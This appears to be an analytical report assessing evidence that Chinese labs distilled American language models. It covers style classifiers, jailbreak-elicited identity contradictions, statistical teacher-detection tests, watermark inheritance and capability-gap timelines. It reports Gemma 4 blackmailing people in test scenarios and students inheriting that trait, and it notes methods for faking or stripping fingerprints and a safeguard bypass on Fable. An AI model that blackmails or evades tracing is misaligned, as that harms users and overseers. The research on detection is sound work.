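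Copyleaks, a company that sells tools for detecting AI-written text, used a similar method to look for a teacher model. In *Detecting Stylistic Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Bitton, Bitton and Nisan (2025) trained three classifiers to recognise text from four model families: Claude, Gemini, Llama and OpenAI's models. They accepted a result only when all three classifiers agreed. On 200,000 test texts from those families, the classifiers disagreed on 1.06%, and the average false-positive rate among the rest was 0.04%.

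The researchers then gave four unfamiliar models the same 13,000 prompts.

| Model | Classed as OpenAI | Classed as Llama | No agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.2% | Almost none | 25.7% |
| Mixtral | 26% | 8.8% | 65% |
| Phi-4 | Under 1% | Under 1% | 99.3% |
| Grok-1 | None | None | 100% |

Copyleaks' classifiers had no category for DeepSeek, so they could only match R1 to one of four families or fail to agree. The 74.2% match with OpenAI therefore does not mean that R1 copied three quarters of its writing from OpenAI. The 0.04% error rate doesn't apply to R1, because Copyleaks measured it only on families the classifiers already knew. Sun and colleagues' classifier, which had a DeepSeek category, rarely confused DeepSeek with ChatGPT.

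Phi-4 is a bigger problem for this method. Microsoft trained it largely on synthetic data, much of it from OpenAI's models, so a good test for OpenAI's influence should have detected it, but the classifiers almost never agreed on its texts. Grok-1 is a weak control because xAI released it as a base model, without tuning it to answer users. R1 does seem to write more like OpenAI's models than the other three do, but the test missed Phi-4, and nobody knows how often it would wrongly flag an independent model.

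Similar web data could also make two models write alike. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) reports that a classifier could tell five public web datasets apart with 60.7% accuracy, against 20% by chance. It also found that models inherit such differences from their training data, and that answers from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were harder to classify than those from other models. Either distillation or overlapping training data would explain the difficulty with those two models.

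Style and self-identification can also conflict. Tian's classifier could tell DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol 98% of the time, even though the DeepSeek model usually called itself ChatGPT. Its teacher could still have been an older OpenAI model. Kimi K3 is a similar case. In a set of tests designed to elicit lies, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used phrases such as "I want to be direct with you" in 88% of its answers, compared with 11% for K3 and none for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. K3 used dashes about as often as GPT-5.2, while Claude used none. If Moonshot did train K3 on Claude's answers, the training did not make K3 write just like Claude.

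### Measuring distillation by contradictions and similarity

In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025), most of them at Chinese institutions, tried to score both kinds of sign. They first looked for identity contradictions, starting with 50 questions about a model's developer, location and technology. They put these questions inside jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's training. A program kept revising the prompts that worked best, and another model judged whether each answer contradicted the facts.

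The strict version of the score counts only answers in which a model claims to be another known model or another company's product. DeepSeek-V3 and Alibaba's Qwen-Max each scored 0.25, and DeepSeek's R1 scored 0.29. About a third of Qwen-Max's contradictory answers referred to Claude. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ByteDance's Doubao produced almost no contradictions. People who checked samples of the judge's strict verdicts agreed with more than 90% of them, so the contradictions themselves are mostly real.

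It is much less clear that these scores measure distillation. The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.288, higher than DeepSeek-V3, and tuning reduced its score to 0.082. For Qwen2.5-72B, the score fell from 0.211 to zero. Lee and colleagues conclude that base models show more distillation, but contaminated training data, followed by tuning that taught the models their correct names, could also explain these results. The test again failed to detect distillation in Phi-4, usually because the model correctly named Microsoft. Some jailbreaks also encouraged role-play, which can lead a model to give a false identity without any distillation.

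The researchers had a model rate how similar two answers to the same question were in style, logic and content, on a scale from 1 to 5. On mathematics problems, the answers of DeepSeek's R1 were as similar to those of OpenAI's o1-preview as the answers of OpenAI's later models were. Comparison with pairs of models whose relationship is known makes this weaker evidence that DeepSeek distilled OpenAI's models than it first appears.

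| Model | Compared with | Known relationship | Similarity on mathematics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | o1-preview | Disputed | 4.68 |
| o3-mini | o1-preview | Same developer | 4.67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Rival developers | 4.11 |
| R1 student, 32 billion parameters | DeepSeek-R1 | Student and teacher | 3.77 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o | Rival developers | 3.73 |

The 32-billion-parameter student learned from R1's answers, yet its own answers were less similar to R1's than Claude's were to GPT-4o's. Scores against different reference models may not be fully comparable, but a measure of distillation should still give a known student a high score. Lee and colleagues showed that similarity rises when a model trains on a teacher's answers, but they trained and tested the model on the same questions, so it could have partly memorised the answers.

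### Traits that students inherit

A student model can pick up more than its teacher's name and style. In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Cloud and colleagues describe an effect they call subliminal learning. In one experiment, they gave a teacher model a preference for owls and had it write only sequences of numbers. A student fine-tuned on these numbers named owls as its favourite animal much more often, although the data did not mention animals.

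The effect requires the teacher and student to share the same base model or have very closely matched ones. If both start from the same weights, training the student to reproduce any of the teacher's outputs tends to move all its weights towards the teacher's, including those responsible for the liking. In a different network, training on the same outputs changes weights that do other things.

For this reason, subliminal learning seldom applies across companies. DeepSeek and Moonshot train their own base models, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not release the base models behind their leading systems. Clear subliminal learning between a closed American model and a Chinese one would suggest a shared set of weights, which would be more serious than training on answers.

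Other traits can pass between unrelated models. Google DeepMind researchers reported in 2026 that base models trained on a teacher's answers picked up traits such as expressing distress, and that removing the examples that mentioned a trait often didn't prevent this. A researcher who replicated the work trained a Qwen base model on answers to 20,000 ordinary prompts from Google's Gemma 3, which tends to express despair when users keep telling it that it is wrong. The Qwen model became gloomier than one trained on Llama's answers, even after the researcher removed the roughly 1,000 examples that showed any negative emotion. Removing nearly twice as many examples made little further difference.

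The same researcher also studied a trait more relevant to the dispute over Chinese models, the denial of politically sensitive facts. A small Qwen model denied about 44% of the documented facts it was asked about, on subjects such as the Tiananmen massacre. A Llama model denied 1% before it was trained on the Qwen model's answers to ordinary prompts, and about 35% afterwards. The researcher had already removed the only four examples, out of 20,000, that an automatic filter flagged as politically sensitive.

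But traits don't transfer reliably. In the experiment with 1,000 everyday answers, a large Qwen model trained on Claude's text called itself Claude 40.3% of the time but still described Taiwan as an inalienable part of China every time the researchers asked. Gemma 4 blackmailed people in nearly every run of a test scenario. Training on its answers raised the blackmail rate from about 5% to 26% in a student built on Nvidia's Nemotron, but a Qwen student almost never blackmailed anyone.

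These experiments work because the researchers know how the student behaved before training and can train a second student on another teacher. An outside observer usually can't make either comparison. For that observer, a shared trait is useful evidence only if it is specific to one teacher and unlikely to come from the web or the developer's own choices.

### Removing, faking and acquiring the signs

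These signs can disappear quickly. Kimi K3 called itself Claude in four of ten answers on 17 July 2026, the day after its release. When the same researchers repeated the test on 20 July, it gave its own name every time. Moonshot probably changed how it served the model, since three days is very little time for retraining. A laboratory can also remove an inherited trait with a small amount of data. In the Tiananmen experiment, adding 660 honest answers about China reduced the student's rate of denial to around 5%.

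Signs are even easier to fake. Tian found that a system prompt could make every substitute model in the test identify itself as the model it replaced. A company that hosts somebody else's model could add such a prompt without telling users. The survey of 102 models left out 25 others because every available host for them inserted hidden instructions. A prompt can also change style. When researchers told GLM 5.2, a Chinese model from Z.AI, that it was Claude, the share of its answers containing Claude's "with you" phrases rose from 12% to 42%.

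A model can pick up another model's style during a conversation, without any training. Tian had DeepSeek V4.1 Flash continue conversations that Claude Sonnet 5.5 had begun. A classifier recognised 97% of DeepSeek's replies as not Claude's when DeepSeek wrote the whole conversation, but only 72% when it continued one of Claude's. Anyone testing for style should therefore start a new conversation for every question and use the developer's own service or released weights.

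None of these signs measures how much capability a student gained. A thousand everyday answers can be enough to change the name a model gives itself. The R1 student in the similarity table improved greatly at mathematics, but its answers did not look especially like R1's. Gudibande and colleagues' students picked up ChatGPT's style without its ability.

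## Statistical tests that look for a model's teacher

A student model that no longer uses its teacher's name or phrases may still predict the teacher's text unusually well. Fine-tuning on the teacher's answers raises the probability that the student assigns to each token in those answers and in similar text. An investigator can therefore measure how well a suspected student predicts each token of a possible teacher's text.

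### The reference-based test

Measuring this for the suspect alone does not work, because some models write text that any other model finds easy to predict. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, correct for this with a reference model, usually an earlier model from the suspect's own line. Ideally, the reference has not learned from any of the possible teachers. The test has five steps:

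1. Choose a set of questions, which need not be the ones used to train the suspect.
2. Collect each candidate teacher's answers to them.
3. Measure how well the suspect and the reference each predict every answer.
4. Average the suspect's improvement over the reference for each candidate, and rank the candidates.
5. Test whether the top candidate's lead over the second is large enough to count as evidence of distillation.

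The score for one answer is

score = ℓ(reference) − ℓ(suspect)

where ℓ is the model's loss (lower is better), the average of −log(probability) over the answer's tokens. Here is an invented example with three candidates:

| Candidate teacher | Reference's loss | Suspect's loss | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1.10 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

The test picks A because the suspect improves on the reference most for A's text. The suspect predicts B's text best, but the reference also predicts it well. A score of 0.30 means that the suspect gives A's tokens, on a geometric average, about 1.35 times the probability that the reference does (e^0.30 ≈ 1.35).

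One candidate always scores highest, even if the suspect model had no teacher. The investigator therefore uses the margin between the top two scores, here 0.20, to decide whether distillation took place. The margin must exceed a threshold, set using models whose history is known, by more than chance would explain. Rawat and colleagues also adjust for the number of candidates and require two separate sets of questions to point to the same teacher.

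### Naming the teacher

Rawat and colleagues first trained their own student models, using four small base models, three teachers and two sets of questions, and kept the 19 whose scores improved. The test identified the right teacher from four candidates for all 19. Without the reference model, the same measurement was right for only 2 of the 19.

The researchers then tried the test on seven public models known to have been trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs: the six students that DeepSeek released and s1.1, a later version of s1. The ten candidate teachers included several Claude models and OpenAI's o1 and o3. The test identified R1 as the teacher of all seven, although the researchers did not know exactly how DeepSeek had trained its students.

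When the test used only R1's final answers, without its reasoning traces, it was right for none of the seven. R1 wrote between 3,600 and 5,100 words per question on average, but fewer than 300 were in the final answer, so most of what the students had learned to imitate was missing. This seriously limits the test's use in the dispute over Chinese models, because many American providers hide their models' traces. The providers could run the test on the original traces, but outsiders could not repeat it without them.

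In one experiment, the test could identify a student's teacher after the student had trained on only 32 examples. A positive result therefore doesn't show that the teacher contributed much to the student's abilities.

### Deciding whether distillation took place

The test was much less reliable when the right teacher might not be among the candidates. Rawat and colleagues tested each of their 19 student models on both sets of questions, with and without its teacher among the candidates, for a total of 76 cases. Guessing would get half of them right.

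| Models tested | How the researchers set the threshold | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Their own students | On other students, with all three teachers represented | 63 of 76 (83%) |
| Their own students | On students of the other two teachers | 46 of 76 (61%) |
| Public R1 students | On the other public R1 students | 26 of 28 (93%) |
| Public R1 students | On the researchers' own students | 15 of 28 (54%) |

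The threshold carries over to new students but not to new teachers, because the size of the signal depends mostly on the teacher. Students of Llama 3.3, which does not write long reasoning traces, had such small margins that the full test detected only one of seven. When the researchers left a teacher out of both the calibration and the list of candidates, the full test wrongly identified another model as the teacher in 5 of 19 cases.

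The second row probably applies to an outsider looking for students of Claude, since few models are publicly known to be Claude's students. Anthropic could train some for calibration. All the negative cases were distilled students whose teacher was missing from the list, so these figures do not measure how often the test would wrongly attribute a teacher to a model that had none.

### What the test found for QwQ, R1 and GPT-OSS

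Rawat and colleagues applied the ranking to three models whose training is uncertain. The clearest result was for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that Alibaba released in March 2025. They used its November 2024 preview as the reference, and R1 ranked first by a wide margin on both sets of questions. R1 came out between the preview and the March release, so Alibaba may have used R1's outputs to improve QwQ. DeepSeek had released R1 under a licence that allows distillation.

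The result for R1 matters more to the dispute but is much weaker. OpenAI's o1 and the preview version of QwQ both ranked near the top, so the ranking does not show whether the teacher was American or Chinese. The reference model was DeepSeek-MoE-16B, a small base model from January 2024, a year before R1. Unlike that model, R1 was trained to reason, which could make it better at predicting any reasoning model's text. DeepSeek-V3's base model, which DeepSeek built R1 from, would have been a much closer reference.

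In the researchers' own checks, changing the reference model changed the test's result for one Llama student trained on GPT-OSS-120B's answers. The test was right when the reference was a model tuned to answer users, but wrong when it was an untuned base model from the same family.

R1 and the QwQ preview ranked highest as possible teachers of GPT-OSS, a pair of open-weight models from OpenAI, which would suggest that OpenAI had distilled Chinese models. But the reference model was GPT-2 XL, from 2019, and o1, a much more obvious teacher for an OpenAI model, ranked low. Rawat and colleagues point out that o1's interface hides its original traces, which lowers its score. If OpenAI did train GPT-OSS on o1's outputs, the ranking was wrong, and it could be wrong in the same way for a Chinese model trained on the outputs of a closed American one.

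The researchers also looked for a more specific sign of o1, which uses unusually many characters outside the basic keyboard set, such as the round bullet. They scored o1's answers twice, once unchanged and once with each of these characters replaced by a code such as "\u2022". A model that has learned o1's habit should predict the altered version less well.

| Model | Reference | Gap between the two versions |
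| --- | --- | --- |
| Four students trained on o1 | Their own base models | 0.057 to 0.073 |
| Nine Llama and Gemma models, not expected to be students of o1 | Earlier models of the same families | −0.073 to 0.037 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 0.937 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-2 XL | 0.831 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-OSS-20B | 0.321 |

R1's gap is about 13 times as large as the biggest gap among the known students of o1, so it may not be the strong evidence it appears to be. The old reference model may account for much of this difference. GPT-OSS-120B's gap fell by more than half when the researchers replaced GPT-2 XL with a closely related model. With an old reference, the gap also reflects everything else that changed between the two models, including any AI-written text in V3's web data. Repeating the test on R1 with V3's base model as the reference would help show whether R1 learned from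 o1.

Rawat and colleagues call these three cases a preliminary exploration, too weak for definite conclusions. They describe the character test, which used only 100 questions, as a cue. One of the six works at OpenAI, which accused DeepSeek of distillation and helped fund the research. The researchers have published their code, so others can check the results on open models.

### Training models for comparison

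In *Poster*, a short paper for a security conference in November, Chen and Du (2026) directly estimate how a model not trained on the teacher's outputs would behave. They train two groups of "shadow models" from the same base model, one on the teacher's reasoning and the other on reference answers written without the teacher. The investigator then checks which group the suspect model resembles when it predicts the teacher's reasoning.

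On a single question the two groups overlap heavily. The researchers therefore add up the evidence over the whole set of questions and calculate

p = (1 + n) / (M + 1)

where M is the number of innocent shadow models and n is how many of them match the teacher at least as closely as the suspect does. With 50 innocent models, the strongest possible result is 1/51, or about 0.02. Evidence at the level of one in a thousand would need 999 of them.

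In the experiment, the teacher was a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and the students were Llama models with 3 billion. The test identified every distilled student and flagged none of the undistilled models. But the researchers tried only this one main pairing, with 500 questions. The undistilled models had not been trained on any other model's reasoning, so the experiment does not show whether the test could tell a student of this teacher from a student of another reasoning model, which is often what investigators need to know.

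The method would take a lot of computing time to apply to a leading model. One hundred shadow models the size of DeepSeek's largest Qwen student would occupy a server with eight H100s for two and a half years, at about nine days each. The investigator also has to know some of the questions in the suspect model's training data, which a provider's logs could supply, and to copy its training procedure, which only its developer knows.

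### Finding the training questions

Another test could show whether a laboratory trained on particular questions. Zhang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models*, noticed that a distilled model is more certain of its wording when it answers a question from its training data. Their score looks at the first 300 tokens of an answer and averages

(1 − p)^0.6

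over the tokens whose probability p is below 1. A token with a probability of 0.999 adds only 0.016 to the sum, while one with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.66. A low average suggests that the model has seen the question before.

Across three sizes of Qwen model and three datasets, the score ranked a question the model had seen ahead of an unseen one 56% to 92% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In the best case, the test found 47% of the training questions while wrongly flagging 1% of the others.

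This test could help providers, whose evidence shows which questions a laboratory sent but not whether it trained on the answers. Anthropic could mix the questions from suspicious accounts with similar ones that the accounts never sent, then check which group the laboratory's model answers with more certainty. The test cannot identify the teacher, however, because a laboratory might have sent a public question to Claude and then trained on another model's answer to it.

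### Watermarks that pass from teacher to student

A provider can make its model easier to trace by watermarking the text it generates. When several next words would do equally well, the watermarking method uses a secret key and the last few words to choose among them. Readers don't notice the watermark, but anyone with the key can check whether the word choices fit it.

In one common scheme, the key marks a quarter of the vocabulary as "green" at each step, and the model favours green tokens. Ordinary text of 10,000 tokens should contain about 2,500 green ones, with a standard deviation of 43. The chance of ordinary text containing 2,700 or more is about two in a million.

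A student model trained on watermarked text learns a faint version of the watermark. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned one Llama model on 100,000 questions and answers written by another. With access to the student's weights, they could detect the watermark when 5% of the training data carried it, with less than a one in 100,000 chance of a false alarm. When they could see only the student's text, about 10% of the data had to be watermarked. If the provider had kept the exact answers it sent, 1% was enough with or without access to the weights.

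These tests need careful design. In an early version, Sander and colleagues gave watermarked prompts to a model that had never learned the watermark, and counted tokens that repeated patterns from the prompts. The test wrongly produced overwhelming evidence that the model had learned it. Excluding the repeated patterns fixed the problem.

Watermarks can also fade with further training. In one experiment, a second round weakened the evidence from odds of about 1 in 10¹⁵ to 1 in 10⁸, which is still very strong. But Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* that a determined developer can remove an inherited watermark completely and keep what the student learned.

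Providers can try to make the watermark easier for students to learn. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that favours the green tokens to which a stand-in for the unknown student already assigns high probability. In a test on school mathematics, with the teacher's accuracy held equal, the method cut the chance of a false alarm from 9% to 1%. A stronger watermark would give firmer evidence but make the teacher's answers worse.

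Another option is to improve the detector. In *Watermark Basins*, a 2026 paper from Meta, Chang, Elsahar and colleagues feed the suspect's text to a small, unrelated model and calculate how that model's parameters would have to change to make the text more likely. They do the same with the teacher's text under the real watermark key and under 999 decoy keys. If the suspect learned from the watermarked teacher, the changes for its text should match those for the real key more closely than those for any decoy.

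The researchers tested this method on 1,200 small student models, allowing one false alarm in a thousand. It detected 79% of them when the watermark depended on one preceding token and 45% when the watermark depended on three. Sander and colleagues' method detected 29% and 1.3%, respectively.

The new test still fails in several situations. It did no better than chance when 10% or less of the training data carried the watermark. It found almost nothing when students trained on mathematics answered questions about code or everyday topics. Some kinds of further training also reduced detection from text nearly to chance. A different test still found the watermark in most of these students, but it used both their weights and their actual training data, which an outside investigator would rarely have.

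### Claude's watermark

Anthropic, one of the companies in the dispute, announced in *How Claude's text watermark works* (14 August 2026) that future Claude models would watermark their text to comply with the EU's AI Act. The method is a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. Chang and colleagues also tested this type of watermark on student models trained entirely on watermarked data, and detected between 78% and 100% of them, depending on the number of preceding tokens.

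Anthropic introduced the watermark in August 2026, too late to help test the accusations made so far. Moonshot released Kimi K3 that July, so K3 cannot have learned the watermark. The watermark may also be weak in code, and coding was a main target of the campaigns Anthropic described. Anthropic explains that code carries less of the watermark because it contains fewer arbitrary choices than ordinary writing.

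An accused state would also have to trust whoever runs the check, because running it requires Anthropic's key. Anthropic offers a detector in private preview to regulators, independent researchers and some other groups, according to its *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. A neutral body could potentially use it to test a suspected student's text without receiving the key. But the detector looks for text that Claude wrote or edited, and the faint pattern in a student's text may need a more sensitive test.

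Watermarked text will also spread across the web, so a model could pick up Claude's watermark from ordinary web data, and this could be mistaken for distillation. Detection requires watermarked text to make up enough of the training data, which gives some protection against this mistake. A little of Claude's writing in a large web dataset is less likely to leave a detectable watermark than a fine-tuning set full of it.

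### Several teachers and a mixed ancestry

The reference-based and shadow-model tests need the suspect model's probabilities for text it did not write, or at least its choice of next token at every point. An investigator can get these from open weights, which DeepSeek and Moonshot have released for their main models. If a laboratory sells only a chat service, the investigator may have only finished answers, which leaves watermark tests as the main option.

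Rawat and colleagues' test also assumes that the suspect had at most one of the candidates as its teacher. Suppose a laboratory trained a model equally on outputs from Claude and GPT, and both teachers score 0.30. The margin between them is zero, so the test would find no distillation. This problem is realistic, since the American agencies accused DeepSeek of using 12 models. The researchers also do not know which model the test would pick if one had written the answers and another had rewritten them. In Chen and Du's experiment, rewriting the teacher's reasoning weakened the evidence, but their test still detected the student models.

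A suitable reference model may not exist either. If Moonshot had already trained Kimi K2.5 on Claude's answers, comparing K3 with K2.5 would show only what K3 had learned since. A laboratory that distils the same teacher for every new model could therefore go undetected each time.

Even a correct match may not mean that the laboratory ever used the teacher. In *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026) traced the models and datasets behind four well-documented open releases, including Olmo 3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super. They used an AI system to follow references through papers, code and dataset descriptions, and found 1,060 verified dependencies, in chains up to eight steps long. For each release, between 75% and 82% of the links led to another organisation's work. The count includes only links that developers had disclosed, so the true number is probably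 higher.

Most of this influence does not show up in the record of whose weights a model was built on. In a wider count of 1,654 links, only 28 connected a model to another whose weights it had used, while 350 involved steps such as writing, filtering or rewriting training data. The developers had not known about some of the links.

One example is DR Tulu, a research model from the Allen Institute for AI. The main text of its paper says that OpenAI's models generated the training data. But an appendix mentions examples from another of the institute's tools, and that tool's code uses Claude Sonnet 3.7 by default. In the same way, a Chinese laboratory's model could pick up a fingerprint of Claude from a public dataset without the laboratory sending Anthropic a request.

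## Comparisons between laboratories and over time

Tests on a finished model may identify its teacher, but they can't measure how much the teacher contributed. Outsiders can get some idea of that by comparing laboratories, and by comparing models from before and after a possible teacher's release. One large Chinese company reportedly refused to distil its rivals' models while others allegedly did so, and the release dates of the possible teachers are known.

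### ByteDance's refusal

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, runs a large AI laboratory called Seed. The fullest account of its policy on distillation is Pekingnology's *ByteDance’s Ban on Distilling Rival AI Models unrelated to U.S. regulatory concern*, which summarises a report by the Chinese journalist Luo Yihang. In early 2023 some engineers used answers from OpenAI's GPT models in research on a smaller model. That April the company introduced checks on such use, and the model team then banned GPT-written text from its training data. ByteDance also compared its models' answers with GPT's, partly to catch data annotators who had secretly used GPT.

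Seed's researchers have argued over the rule at least three times since. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, some of them proposed adding answers from closed American models to Seed's training data. They proposed it again about a year later, when American laboratories were installing Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Chinese companies could not buy. They argued that the American models' answers would show which approaches already worked, so Seed would not have to use scarce compute to explore every path. After Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, they suggested distilling only open-weight models, which ByteDance could run on its own servers. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, rejected that as well, reportedly telling the team, "We can accept being temporarily behind, but do not distill."

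These details come from unnamed insiders and reflect well on ByteDance. TechNode (2026) cautions that Zhang's reported statement is not a companywide ban on every form of distillation, and Seed may still distil ByteDance's own models. In December 2023, ByteDance responded to an allegation that it had used OpenAI's technology to build its own model by saying it had complied with OpenAI's terms, according to The Star's *TikTok owner ByteDance says use of OpenAI technology in compliance* (2023). Anthropic has not accused ByteDance of distilling Claude, which is consistent with the reported ban, but Anthropic can only name the campaigns it detects.

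Semafor's *ByteDance forbids distillation of rival AI models* (2026) reports that smaller Chinese laboratories have since overtaken ByteDance's best models. Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned distilling rival AI models in 2023*, adds that Anthropic has accused several of them of distillation. This is some of the best evidence that distillation matters, because Pekingnology describes one of these laboratories, Moonshot, as a much smaller company with less money and computing power than ByteDance.

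ByteDance's lag is hard to measure, though. ByteDance's *Seed 2.0 Official Launch* (2026) reports that its Seed 2.0 model ranked sixth for text and third for vision on a leaderboard of users' votes in February 2026. Epoch AI's data for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark results into a single scale, include no ByteDance model. The accounts of ByteDance's larger resources give no compute figures either. The company has also put a lot of effort into video generation, where it is among the world's leaders, so its language models might have trailed even if it had distilled.

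Compute is a poor guide to a laboratory's results. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, about 120 times its estimate for DeepSeek-V3.2. The two models score within half a point of each other on the index, although DeepSeek's came out five months later. The several-fold saving attributed to distillation in experiments would explain only a small part of the difference in compute.

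### The accused companies compared with each other

If answers from American models were the main source of progress, the companies that collected the most should have gained the most. In mid-February 2026, just before Anthropic published its first counts, the five Chinese companies in this table were within about two points of each other on the index.

| Company | Best model in mid-February 2026 | Best model by 1 September 2026 | Gain |
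| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.5 Plus, 147.2 | Qwen 3.8 Max, 156.4 | 9.2 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.5, 148.2 | Kimi K3, 157.3 | 9.1 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3.2, 146.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro (August), 155.2 | 8.7 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5, 146.2 | GLM-5.2, 152.0 | 5.8 |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-M2.5, 146.8 | MiniMax-M3, 147.8 | 1.0 |

MiniMax accounted for about four fifths of the exchanges in the February count but gained the least, while DeepSeek accounted for about 1% and gained almost nine points. The comparison is rough because the counts cover only Claude and may be incomplete, and M3's score could be off by three or four points. Still, a large supply of Claude's answers did not guarantee progress.

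The companies' strengths match their alleged requests somewhat better. Moonshot's requests to Claude were mostly about coding, data analysis and tool use. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that K3 came first in a front-end coding test, ahead of Claude Fable 5, but solved only about 39% of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics questions. DeepSeek's few requests concentrated on reasoning and grading. According to The Decoder, CAISI, a US government testing centre, found that DeepSeek V4 nearly matched the best American models only in mathematics.

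Distillation would produce this pattern, but so would a company's priorities. A company that wants a good coding model will ask Claude about coding and also spend most of its own reinforcement learning on coding.

### Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and their possible teachers

Release dates can rule out some accusations of distillation, because a model cannot be trained on the outputs of one that does not exist yet. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 seven days later, and Moonshot announced Kimi K3 after 37 days. Lambert argues from these dates that Fable 5 probably had no effect on either model. That conflicts with Kratsios's accusation that Moonshot used Fable 5 to train K3.

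Lambert is almost certainly right about GLM-5.2, because a week is hardly enough to collect answers, train on them and test the result. The dates are less decisive for K3. Fable 5 came too late for K3's pre-training, but fine-tuning can be quick. By the same arithmetic as for Kimi K2, about 480 H100s could train K3 in a day on 26 billion tokens, the most that Moonshot is likely to have collected in its earlier campaign. The work that Lambert says follows, which includes filtering more data and a great deal of reinforcement learning, takes longer. Moonshot could have added some of Fable 5's answers late in training, but they are unlikely to be the main reason for K3's score.

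Fable 5 was also harder to obtain for part of this time. Fortune (2026) reports that the US government temporarily imposed export controls on Fable and on Mythos, a more restricted Anthropic model, after researchers at Amazon bypassed Fable's safeguards. K3 still arrived months before analysts had expected a Chinese model of its strength. This is weak evidence of what a cut-off would do, because Moonshot must have done most of K3's training before the controls began, and any effect would appear in later models.

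The dates also mean that K3 could have been distilled from an older model. Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, eight months before K3, and K3 sometimes produces the label that programmers use to request Opus 4.5.

K3 scored 6.3 points more than Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released in April. K3's much larger size is a simpler explanation than distillation for part of this improvement. It has more than three times as many active parameters as the original Kimi K2, and probably took between 1.7 and 3.6 times as much compute as Epoch AI estimates for K2.5.

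The timing of Alibaba's gains only partly fits distillation. Anthropic's first report on Alibaba dated the start of the company's distillation campaign to 22 April 2026. Alibaba's best score then rose by 4.2 points with Qwen3.7-Max, released on 19 May, only 27 days later. Over the next 75 days, when the campaign should have had more effect, the score rose by another 2.9 points, a rate of 14 points a year, which is the same as the long-run pace of the American frontier. Each score is uncertain by about two points, and Alibaba may have collected answers before April.

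Anthropic's disclosure in February 2026 is another possible test, since it should have made access harder for the companies it named. Moonshot improved by about 14 points a year between July 2025 and January 2026, and by almost 20 points a year from then until K3. MiniMax hardly improved. But the disclosure did not really cut off access, because American officials and OpenAI say that Moonshot kept extracting answers for months.

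### The gap between American and Chinese models

Epoch AI calculated from data up to December 2025 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The table below uses the index scores of 1 September 2026, so it leaves out models released that autumn. Each model listed set a new Chinese record. The last column gives the time since an American model first scored at least as high.

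| Chinese model | Score | Points behind the best American model | First American model to score as high | Months behind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V2, May 2024 | 124.6 | 3.0 | GPT-4 | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 139.7 | 3.0 | o1 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, July 2025 | 144.8 | 2.7 | o3 | 3.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 | 146.1 | 4.2 | o3 | 6.7 |
| Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 148.2 | 6.9 | GPT-5 | 5.7 |
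| Qwen3.7-Max, May 2026 | 153.6 | 8.2 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 5.2 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 157.3 | 5.2 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4 |

The same three points corresponded to a lag of almost 14 months in May 2024 and about one month in January 2025, because the best American models had barely improved in the year before DeepSeek-V2 and then improved sharply with the first reasoning models. The lag in months is also sensitive to small errors. If R1 had matched only o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024, it would have been four months behind.

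A quick way to turn points into months is to divide by the frontier's rate of progress. Epoch AI finds that the American frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. K3 rounds to 157 in the September data, but SCSP gives 158 for K3 and 163 for Fable 5, which makes the gap

(163 − 158) ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 4.3 months

The unrounded September scores give a gap of 4.4 months. If the errors in the two scores are independent, their 90% intervals allow a gap of one to eight months. This method also ignores the five weeks between the two releases. Measured from the date when Epoch AI's trend line reached K3's score, K3 is about five months behind. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) estimates a similar gap of 4.4 to 5.3 months from a preliminary score.

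Other measures differ on whether the gap is narrowing or widening. The UK's AI Security Institute puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV. CAISI says the gap is widening and that V4-Pro only matches GPT-5, a model eight months older. DeepSeek's own paper, quoted by CFR, puts V4 three to six months behind. On Epoch AI's index, V4-Pro scores just below GPT-5, which supports CAISI's assessment of that one model.

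### Why a steady gap fits both explanations

A roughly constant gap may look like evidence of copying, since a student has to wait for its teacher. Suppose that F(t) is the American frontier's score at time t, in years, and that it rises by 14 points a year. A laboratory that reproduces each American model d years later scores

F(t − d) = F(t) − 14d

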